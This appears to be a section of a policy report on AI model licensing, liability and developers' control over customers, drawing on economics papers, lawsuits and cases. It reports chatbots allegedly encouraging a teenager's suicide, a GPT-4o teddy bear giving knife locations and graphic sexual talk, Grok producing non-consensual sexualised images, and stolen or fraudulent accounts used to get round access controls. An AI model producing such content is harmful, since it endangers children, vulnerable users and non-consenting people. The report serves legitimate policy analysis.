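### Access to a platform and control of it

Handheld computers, the forerunners of smartphones, provide evidence on what licensing adds to innovation. The owner of a handheld operating system could open it by granting other firms access to build devices for it, or could go further and give up some control over the system itself.

Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, separately measured the effects of granting access and giving up control for 21 handheld systems between 1990 and 2004. Giving independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner gave. Giving up control as well had a further positive effect, about a tenth as large.

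This distinction applies well to AI, where a hosted licence grants access and a weight-transfer licence gives up a good deal of control. If AI resembles handheld computers, hosted licences bring most of the new products, and transferring the weights adds little benefit to offset its risks.

The resemblance may be weaker than that. A firm with the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose, which could be worth much more than influence over a handheld operating system was. There were also only 21 systems, and their owners chose when to open them and may have done so when they already expected many new devices. The number of new devices also doesn't measure safety. Five times as many products could mean five times as many chances for one to be faulty, or could give customers a safer one to switch to.

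Some improvements are hard to make from outside. In another paper on handhelds, *Does Opening a Platform Stimulate Innovation?*, Boudreau distinguished innovations in a single component from those that affect the whole system, and found that the system-wide ones benefited from tight, integrated control. Some AI safety features are also system-wide. For example, the model, the app and the operating system may all have to work together for an agent to ask permission before it deletes a file.

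Firms can also get that coordination without integrating. According to *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, a later chapter on the same industry, most of the successful platform owners opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system. An AI developer that licenses hosted access and sets common technical rules does much the same.

### Who should make which decisions

These industries differ in whether the owner or the licensee does the work that matters most. *Controlling vs. Enabling* (Hagiu and Wright, 2019) models when an owner should control a decision and when it should leave it to an agent, such as a franchisee. One example is a hair salon, which can employ its stylists or rent chairs to independent ones.

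In the simplest version, the salon's revenue is

βa + φq + ΦQ

where q is the stylist's own effort, Q is the owner's effort in maintaining and advertising the salon, and a is a decision that either could make, such as how much to spend on equipment. The Greek letters measure how much each contributes to revenue. Each action costs half its square. A contract can divide the revenue but can't specify the effort, so a person who keeps 60 percent of the revenue does 60 percent of what would be best for the two together.

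The side whose effort matters more should get the larger share of the revenue, so that it keeps working hard. That side should also control a, because it has more reason to spend enough on it. The stylist should therefore have control if φ is greater than Φ, and the owner should have it if φ is smaller.

When β and φ are 1 and Φ is 2, the owner's effort matters more. The paper's formulas then give a joint profit of 2.58 if the owner controls the spending and 2.33 if the stylist does, compared with 3 if both could commit to the best effort. If φ is 2 and Φ is 1, the first two figures swap.

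Hagiu and Wright model local knowledge as a cost advantage. A stylist who knows what her customers like might get the same result from cheaper equipment. In the example where the owner's effort matters more, giving her control is better only if her cost is below about 55 percent of the owner's, so a modest advantage in local knowledge doesn't outweigh the loss of incentive. They conclude that decisions that cost nothing to carry out should go to whoever is better informed.

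For a medical product, this suggests dividing the work between the app maker and the model developer. The app maker probably knows best whether nurses need the model to discuss lethal doses, and changing that setting costs little. Finding new ways that criminals get around the safeguards is expensive, and a developer that sees attacks on many customers is better placed to do it. A hosted licence can allow this division. But Hagiu and Wright also show that when the two sides have similar costs, splitting the costly decisions between them is worse than giving them all to one side.

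The number of agents also matters, because the owner's work on a shared product raises revenue for every agent. If the owner must treat all N agents alike, the agents should have control only if φ² exceeds NΦ². With 100 agents, each agent's effort would have to matter more than ten times as much as the owner's. A frontier model that thousands of app makers use looks like a strong case for leaving the main decisions with the developer, unless local effort matters a great deal.

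An owner that can treat agents differently may do best by running some outlets and licensing others, even if all the agents are identical. The owner keeps a larger share of the revenue from the outlets it runs, which gives it a stronger reason to improve the shared product, while licensing keeps the operators of the other outlets motivated. If β, φ and NΦ² all equal 1, for example, the owner profits most by running half of the outlets and licensing the other half. This may partly explain why McDonald's both owns and franchises restaurants, and it could also apply to a developer that sells its own chatbot alongside an API.

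The case for central control also depends on how agents affect each other. When one agent's care improves the reputation of all the others, as with a shared restaurant brand, each agent does too little, which strengthens the case for central control. When agents take customers from each other, moderate rivalry can offset their tendency to do too little, so leaving them in control may be better. Tsoy's competing deployers bought extra safety for a similar reason.

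Hagiu and Wright's model is a theory of profit, though, and they do not test it on safety data. In their model, as in Tsoy's, neither side has a reason to pay for a safeguard that protects only outsiders.

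## Who answers for harm

A firm has more reason to protect strangers if it must pay when its product hurts them. For that threat to work, people must be able to identify the responsible firm, the firm must have been able to prevent the harm, it must have enough money to pay, and someone must be able to hold it accountable. If any of these conditions fails, the firm can take risks at other people's expense.

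Vertical integration makes the responsible firm easy to identify, because the same company trained the model, built the product and advertised it. Under a licence, a victim may not know whose model gave the bad advice, and the developer and the app maker can blame each other. Integration also tends to give the victim a richer company to sue, since most app makers are much smaller than the developers they buy from.

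It is less clear which arrangement does better on the other two conditions. Sometimes only the app maker could have prevented the harm, for example by noticing that nurses were misreading the model's answers. Licensing also adds companies that can hold the developer to account. A hospital that buys a model has a contract, lawyers and engineers, whereas a consumer has usually only accepted the terms of service.

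### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. Because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, the Raines don't have to work out which company was responsible for which part. They still have to prove that the product was defective or that OpenAI was careless, and that this caused Adam's death. OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

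In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others in February, over Matthew Raine's objection, and paused them all until one judge could take charge. The lawyers who asked for the grouping said the original eight cases shared the core claims that OpenAI had released an unreasonably dangerous product, had not tested it properly and had failed to warn its users.

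The group was still growing in October, when *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new private suits that the lawyers expected to join it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, as Florida had in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. This kind of claim is easiest to bring against a company that sells to consumers under its own name, because a developer that sold only to other businesses would make fewer promises to the public.

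Even a developer that runs the whole product can deny that it could have prevented the harm. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

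A court can give direct orders to a developer that runs its own app. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April a California judge told OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. The man could still have turned to a rival chatbot. But if OpenAI's model had been available only through licensed apps, he could have kept using it by signing up with another app maker.

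Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app from the start-up Character Technologies. Garcia sued the start-up and Google, where the start-up's founders had earlier built a chatbot called LaMDA. Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed the app, so Garcia also had to prove that Google shared responsibility.

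The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of 21 May, allowed her to pursue Google on two theories:

- Google might be liable as a component maker if it supplied a defective part that caused the harm. It might also be liable if it took a substantial part in building a component into the app and this made the app defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services.
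- Google might be liable for aiding and abetting if it actually knew that the start-up was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA.

At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google told reporters that the companies were "entirely separate", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The law professor Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google or the start-up might have fixed the early problems, and that evidence of those fixes could have overturned the finding about Google's knowledge.

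Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never heard that evidence. It dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The case therefore produced no final ruling on when a larger firm must answer for an app maker's product. The two companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

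The May order could still influence how developers license their models, sometimes for the worse. The judge stressed that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs, unlike Twitter, whose services in a 2023 Supreme Court case were open to everyone. By that reasoning, a developer that works closely with a few licensees takes on more legal risk than one that sells the same API to anyone. Yet evidence from airlines suggests that close, long-term partners behave better. A developer that studies its model's dangers also creates evidence that it knew about them.

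Garcia's case is only a partial guide to licensing, because Character Technologies had its own model and ran its own app. The only licence in the case was one it granted to Google for that model. Google agreed to the $2.7 billion deal for it in August 2024 and rehired the start-up's founders, which Garcia alleged left behind "a shell of a company".

### European rules along the supply chain

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the company that provides a general-purpose model and the company that provides a finished AI system. A developer that offers a chatbot built on its own model has both sets of duties. If it licenses the model to an independent maker of recruitment software, the duties are split between the two companies.

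Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a model's developer to keep technical documents for regulators and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Licensing therefore gives outsiders some knowledge of the model's limits. An integrated developer owes regulators the same documents but has no independent app makers to inform.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system (such as software that ranks job applicants), substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A developer can therefore easily limit its duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms.

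These rules will have little force for another year. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect this summer postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to August 2028.

A licensee that retrains a model may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a licensee would have to use more than 10²⁵, far more than almost any app maker can afford. Even then, the licensee's duties as a model provider would cover only its own changes.

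The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger here, because removing a model's safeguards takes much less than a third of the computing used to train it. A licensee that receives the weights could make a model far more dangerous without becoming its provider under the guidelines. The licensee might still have duties for the finished system, but the Act's rules on the model itself would still apply to the developer, which may be unable to undo the change.

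According to Orrick, the amendments also make the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from its corporate group. When an independent firm builds on a licensed model, a national authority usually supervises its app, while the AI Office supervises the model. A single supervisor can more easily trace a fault from the model to the product, but an integrated developer then has only one office to win over, and nobody else can step in if that office is slow.

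The AI Office has strong powers to inspect a model, however the developer distributes it. Under European Union rules adopted in 2026, the Commission can demand the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators did.

### Paying victims in Europe

The AI Act mainly lets regulators fine companies. Victims can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it.

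The Directive also covers makers of components. A hosted model probably counts as one, since the definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work. If a chatbot or medical app injures someone with bad advice, responsibility would fall roughly as follows:

| Cause of the bad advice | Who must pay |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the model, in the developer's own product | Developer |
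| The same flaw, in a licensee's app | App maker and developer; the victim can claim the full amount from either |
| The app maker's poor design around a sound model | App maker |
| A licensee's retraining that substantially changed the product | Licensee, as if it had made the product |

When a flaw in the model causes harm, licensing gives the victim a second company to sue, and the developer remains liable. The developer can't use its terms of service to escape this liability, though it can ask an app maker to share the cost. The gap is in the third row, where the victim may get nothing if the app maker is bankrupt, even though the developer is rich.

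The Directive also links liability to continuing control. A company is normally not liable for a defect that appeared only after it released the product, but it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under its control. A developer that hosts its model keeps that control and so remains liable for new defects. One that hands over the weights may lose both the control and the liability, which gives developers worried about liability a reason to prefer the riskier kind of licence.

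These rules leave out many kinds of harm. The Directive entitles only individuals to compensation, for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to private property or data, so a bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud can't claim under it. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal to make it easier to sue companies for careless use of AI, so those claims depend on national law.

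### American rules

In the United States, most injury claims depend on state law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both the model's developer and the app maker, but each can still argue that the other is at fault.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put more of the burden on developers. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

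Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would divide liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue a developer for defective design or inadequate warnings, and would make a deployer liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act would protect a developer from suits when a professional, such as a doctor, relied on its AI in serving a client, if the developer had published details of how the system worked. The first bill would give developers more reason to vet their licensees, while the second would lower their legal risk in selling to hospitals without much supervision.

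*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build frontier models, rather than particular models or uses. The rules would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a threshold, so it could not escape them by moving its products to another company. They would also cover work that never reaches a customer, such as guarding algorithmic secrets, but they would do nothing directly about a careless app maker.

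### Firms too small to pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose an app maker has $2 million, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that its product will cause an accident costing $100 million. A safety check for $100,000 a year would halve that chance and so prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year. But the app maker can lose only its $2 million, so the check would reduce its own expected losses by only $10,000 a year, and it won't pay for it.

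A rich developer that owned the same product would pay for the check. One that licensed the model might too, if the law made it cover the $98 million that the app maker could not pay. The check would reduce its expected liability by $490,000, so the developer would have good reason to require the check or pay for it. If the law holds only the app maker responsible, an indemnity in the licence doesn't help victims, because a promise to repay the developer's losses adds no money to compensate victims.

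A large company that fears lawsuits may also take advantage of this by leaving risky work to small firms with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied American industries whose hazards could take many years to make people ill. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

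That effect is large, but it is inferred from differences between industries, and some industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons. Slow diseases are also an extreme case, because a small firm can close long before its victims fall ill. The harm that the chatbot lawsuits describe appeared within months, when the company was still there to sue. Hidden flaws in medical or engineering software would be more like the industrial hazards.

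If Garcia's allegations are true, something like this happened with Character.AI. Her complaint alleges that Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021 because of its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders left Google to start a company that could avoid those policies without harming Google's brand. Google denies any role in the app. Because the case settled, no court will decide whether the allegations are true unless the parties reopen it.

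Oil shipping law shows one way to make sure that a liable firm can pay for the harm it causes. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made tanker owners and operators liable for spills, so an oil company could reduce its exposure by hiring other firms' ships. But the Act also requires owners and operators to prove in advance that they can pay for a spill up to a set limit, usually through insurance or a guarantor. A developer could likewise require its licensees to carry insurance, and an insurer would have its own reasons to check on them.

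Integration helps with compensation for accidents of ordinary size, but no arrangement makes a firm able to pay for the worst harms. Loss of control or a biological attack could lead to a long failure of the power grid or a pandemic, which could cost more than any developer is worth. Disasters on that scale call for rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

### Protection for certified developers

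*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing some lawsuits with safety standards set by private regulators. A government commission would license these regulators, which would also audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that earned a certificate would be immune from tort claims (private suits for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of their models.

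The immunity would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its model, such as fraud by a model that escaped from internal testing. Developers would still have to obey consumer-protection laws, so suits like those of the attorneys general could probably continue. Ball also suggests a possible ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage, above which a developer would lose the immunity or only be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

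Ball's case for this rests partly on who gets sued. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If it had hurt someone, Ball argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers aren't held liable for crimes that customers commit with them. He also points out that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, and that most cases, like Garcia's, end without a trial and so set no precedent.

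The comparison with electricity is weaker for hosted models, because a power company can't tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's, but a developer that reads its traffic can sometimes recognise a request for malware and refuse it. The comparison works better for weight-transfer licences and for cloud deals in which the developer doesn't see the traffic. It is also unclear what counts as misuse. OpenAI says Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, while his parents say its design was defective. Courts would still have to decide many of the same questions before they could apply the immunity.

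The main objection is that private regulators would compete for business by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would strip immunity from every developer that regulator had certified. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator with careless clients. This could work if there were many regulators of modest size. If all the big developers chose the same one, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well hesitate.

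The immunity would most benefit a developer that licenses widely, because it has the most customers whose behaviour it can't control. The immunity would remove one reason to keep a model in-house and one reason to turn away a doubtful licensee. Its effect on public safety depends on whether the private standards made developers vet their customers at least as carefully as the fear of lawsuits does now. If they didn't, people harmed by a bankrupt app maker could lose their only chance of being compensated.

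## Control over what customers do with a model

Lawsuits and fines mostly come after someone has suffered harm, but a developer that licenses its model can try to prevent misuse by choosing its customers, setting terms for how they use the model, and cutting off anyone who breaks those terms. A developer that sells only its own products has these powers over every user directly, whether or not it uses them. Under a licence, these powers weaken with each intermediary between the developer and the user.

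Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a cloud firm, which sells it to a software company, which makes a homework app for schools. The developer chose the cloud firm but has probably never heard of the schools. The developer's ban on sexual content binds a school only if both the cloud firm and the software company put it in their own contracts. If a school breaks the ban, the developer can ask the cloud firm to act or cut the firm off. The cloud firm knows that the developer is unlikely to cut it off, because thousands of innocent customers would lose access too.

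If each of the three sellers had a 90 percent chance of including and enforcing the ban, it would reach the school only 73 percent of the time. Real chains can do better because an intermediary may be stricter than the developer. For example, a company that sells to schools has its own reasons to keep sexual content out.

| Power | Over a direct customer | Over a customer's customer | What helps to restore it |
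|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | Developer decides | Intermediary decides, and the developer may never learn the name | Identity checks, which the developer can require of the intermediary |
| Setting terms | Developer's own contract applies | Terms apply only if the intermediary passes them on | Flow-down terms, and audits of whether intermediaries enforce them |
| Cutting off | Developer closes the account | Developer must ask the intermediary, or cut it off entirely | Hosting the model, with a separate identifier for each end customer |

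Developers can also offer tiers of access. A new customer gets the model with strict safeguards, and the developer relaxes them only for customers who have shown who they are and why they need more access. These measures all cost money, and some lead honest customers to choose a rival with fewer checks.

### A teddy bear built on an OpenAI model

Kumma was a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of the bear on 13 November 2025. According to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), Kumma suggested where to find knives in the home and explained how to light a match. When the testers raised a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in graphic detail and introduced new topics of its own. PIRG acknowledged that children were unlikely to ask the same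 follow-up questions as its adult testers.

As Landymore reported in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, OpenAI's policies already required companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also offered tools for detecting such content, but FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead. OpenAI had therefore left the most important safeguard, content moderation, to its customer, while telling the public that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13.

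OpenAI cut off FoloToy quickly once outsiders had found the problem. On 14 November, a day after publishing its report, PIRG said that OpenAI had told it of the suspension. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that FoloToy had violated its policies. FoloToy withdrew its whole range and began a safety audit.

Less than two weeks later, Kumma was back on sale. FoloToy said it had strengthened its filters and was gradually restoring sales. It isn't clear which model the bear used after its return. Landymore wrote in December that Kumma had returned with OpenAI's GPT-5, and by March 2026 FoloToy was advertising GPT-5.1. But OpenAI told PIRG in March that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

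In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggested that FoloToy might be advertising falsely, might have opened an account under another name, or might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access through another company that sells OpenAI's models. Each explanation points to a different weakness in the ban, and OpenAI hasn't given enough information for outsiders to tell which is right.

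PIRG also tested how easily a new toymaker could sign up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (the developer of the Grok chatbot) asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were advertised as running on Gemini.

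A dishonest toymaker could have lied to Anthropic, so asking customers whether they make products for children is a weak check by itself. Still, the developer could test the products of the companies that say yes. Verifying customers' identities would help more, because a ban does little if the developer can't recognise a banned customer that returns.

A year later the results were mixed. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. Alilo's plastic bunny, which had claimed to run on a smaller version of GPT-4o when PIRG tested it in 2025, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave testers a list of ten places to look for knives. Kumma's maker improved its toy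 after losing access to OpenAI's models, but it had also received far more bad publicity than Alilo, so the loss of access may have had little to do with the improvement.

Shops and legislators have since made some of the choices that the developers left open. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and now required AI toymakers to get approval before selling. A shop can stop selling a bad toy, but it can't repair the ones that families already own. California will ban the sale of certain AI companion toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027, and New York will ban some for children aged 12 and under for five years from February.

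A vertically integrated OpenAI would presumably not have sold Kumma, since it didn't want young children using its own chatbot. That counts in favour of integration for this kind of harm. However, FoloToy could then have built the bear on another company's model, and if that model's weights were published, nobody could have suspended FoloToy's access.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike FoloToy, which had little power over OpenAI, the US military has a great deal of power over its suppliers, and in 2026 it used that power to challenge Anthropic's terms of use.

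Claude reached the military partly through contractors. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a court opinion.

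A developer that supplies its model through another company may not know how customers use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether they had, but said that any use of Claude had to comply with its policies.

In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

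The best argument for the department is that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto military operations that the law allows, because voters have no say over who runs Anthropic but can remove a government. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could enable surveillance on a scale that existing law had not anticipated.

The government also argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy answered in a March filing that the company couldn't do this once Claude was running inside the military's closed systems, and that even an update would need approval from the government and the cloud provider. If he is right, Anthropic had already given up its power to cut off this customer quickly. It could rely only on its terms, and it would have struggled to find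 out whether the military was breaking them.

Contractors also gave the government a way to put pressure on Anthropic. Hegseth announced in February that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and resell Claude, so the announcement, taken literally, would have closed Anthropic's main routes to business customers. A developer that sold only its own products would have had fewer partners to lose, though it would probably still have needed the cloud companies' computers.

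On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Under her order, the Pentagon may choose another supplier but may not forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

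On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its information systems, whether the department or its contractors put it there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was considering its options.

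Unless a higher court changes either ruling, a contractor can't build Claude into the department's systems but can use it for other work. Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the department as a customer. Its refusal may have changed little about what the military can do with AI, because other developers were willing to sell to it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. This approach relies more on control of the running model and less on a supplier's right to refuse. It is probably the stronger kind of control if it works as OpenAI described,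 but outsiders can't check how it works on classified systems.

### Stolen accounts and unlicensed resale

A developer that vets its customers can still end up serving people who use a customer's stolen credentials. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including Azure's service for OpenAI's models, and had resold the access. Microsoft, which later named the group Storm-2139, said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that buyers used the access to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

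The lawsuit let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified others in the United States but would not name them yet, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The honest customers whose credentials were stolen had probably passed whatever checks Microsoft made. Closing their accounts would have stopped the thieves but also disabled the customers' own products, so a seller needs a way to replace stolen credentials without cutting off their owner. The case also shows an advantage of licensing through a large intermediary, because Microsoft had investigators and lawyers who could pursue a criminal group across several countries, which a small app maker could not have done.

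Vertical integration would not have solved the problem, because thieves also steal accounts for first-party products. But it might reduce the damage from each theft. A consumer's account usually allows much less use than a company's API account, and the developer can put tighter limits on what people do with it.

Unlicensed resale can also give developers access to a model they want to distill. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, though distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself. Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said commercial resellers had supplied some of the access.

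The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so closing a single account would have achieved almost nothing. The developer never licensed this kind of reseller, which hasn't agreed to any flow-down terms and has no reason to reveal its customers.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

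The added danger from distillation depends on what the copying company does next. It may copy some of the original model's abilities without its safeguards, and if it then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. But if the company only uses the distilled model to run a harmless customer-service bot, the only harm is that the original developer loses money.

Keeping a model out of the API would make large-scale copying harder, but others can also collect the text that a first-party chatbot produces. Only restricting the model to internal use would completely prevent copying by this method. For a developer that wants customers, identity checks that its resellers must also perform are probably more useful than a ban on licensing.

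### One owner and no intermediary

Misuse can be common even where one company controls everything, which suggests that intermediaries aren't its main cause. Grok's image generator is a strong example. Elon Musk's company xAI had owned the model, the Grok app and the social network X since March 2025, and users could call up Grok on X by mentioning it in a post. xAI could change the model, close an account or remove an image without anyone else's permission.

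Around the end of December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million images. The estimate doesn't show how many of the adults were real people who had not consented, but even a small fraction would be a very large number of victims.

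xAI acted slowly for a company with so much control. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such images without forbidding the images. On 14 January, X said that it had blocked all users there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators in Britain had opened an investigation. Musk had warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, but he had also replied to some of the altered pictures with laughing emojis, Reuters reported.

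The changes were incomplete. Reuters journalists later gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, telling it that the people had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. The test was small, but it suggests that the technology for refusing existed and that xAI had chosen looser limits than its rivals.

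Vertical integration gave xAI the power to stop the misuse but did not make it want to. The images drew attention to both Grok and X, and most of the harm fell on people who weren't paying for either. OpenAI had less direct control over the teddy bear, yet it suspended FoloToy within about a day of PIRG's report. The comparison isn't quite fair, since OpenAI loses almost nothing by cutting off a small toymaker, while restricting Grok meant weakening xAI's own product. But that difference supports some separation between the developer and the app, because a developer may be more willing to act against a customer than against itself.

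Independent companies can also lack the will to cut off a product. In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their app stores, but both companies left the apps in place. An outside firm will hesitate to cut off a popular product, and Apple and Google also had commercial reasons to avoid a fight with Musk.

### Licensing to a few customers

Some developers now license their most dangerous models only to customers they have vetted. This preserves most of the control that comes with integration while letting outsiders use the model. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It began with about fifty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.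 Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers could get similar tools.

All three powers are stronger in such a programme because Anthropic can look into each applicant, negotiate terms for a specific purpose, and cut off one member without affecting thousands of others. The prospect of future access also gives members a reason to behave, as with the regional airlines that large carriers trusted most.

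The method is hard to extend to every customer. If a proper check took ten hours of staff time, Anthropic could check fifty organisations in 500 hours, but checking a million API customers would take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 people working for a year. Tiers make the work manageable by reserving proper checks for the few customers who want a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic now does this with Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber.

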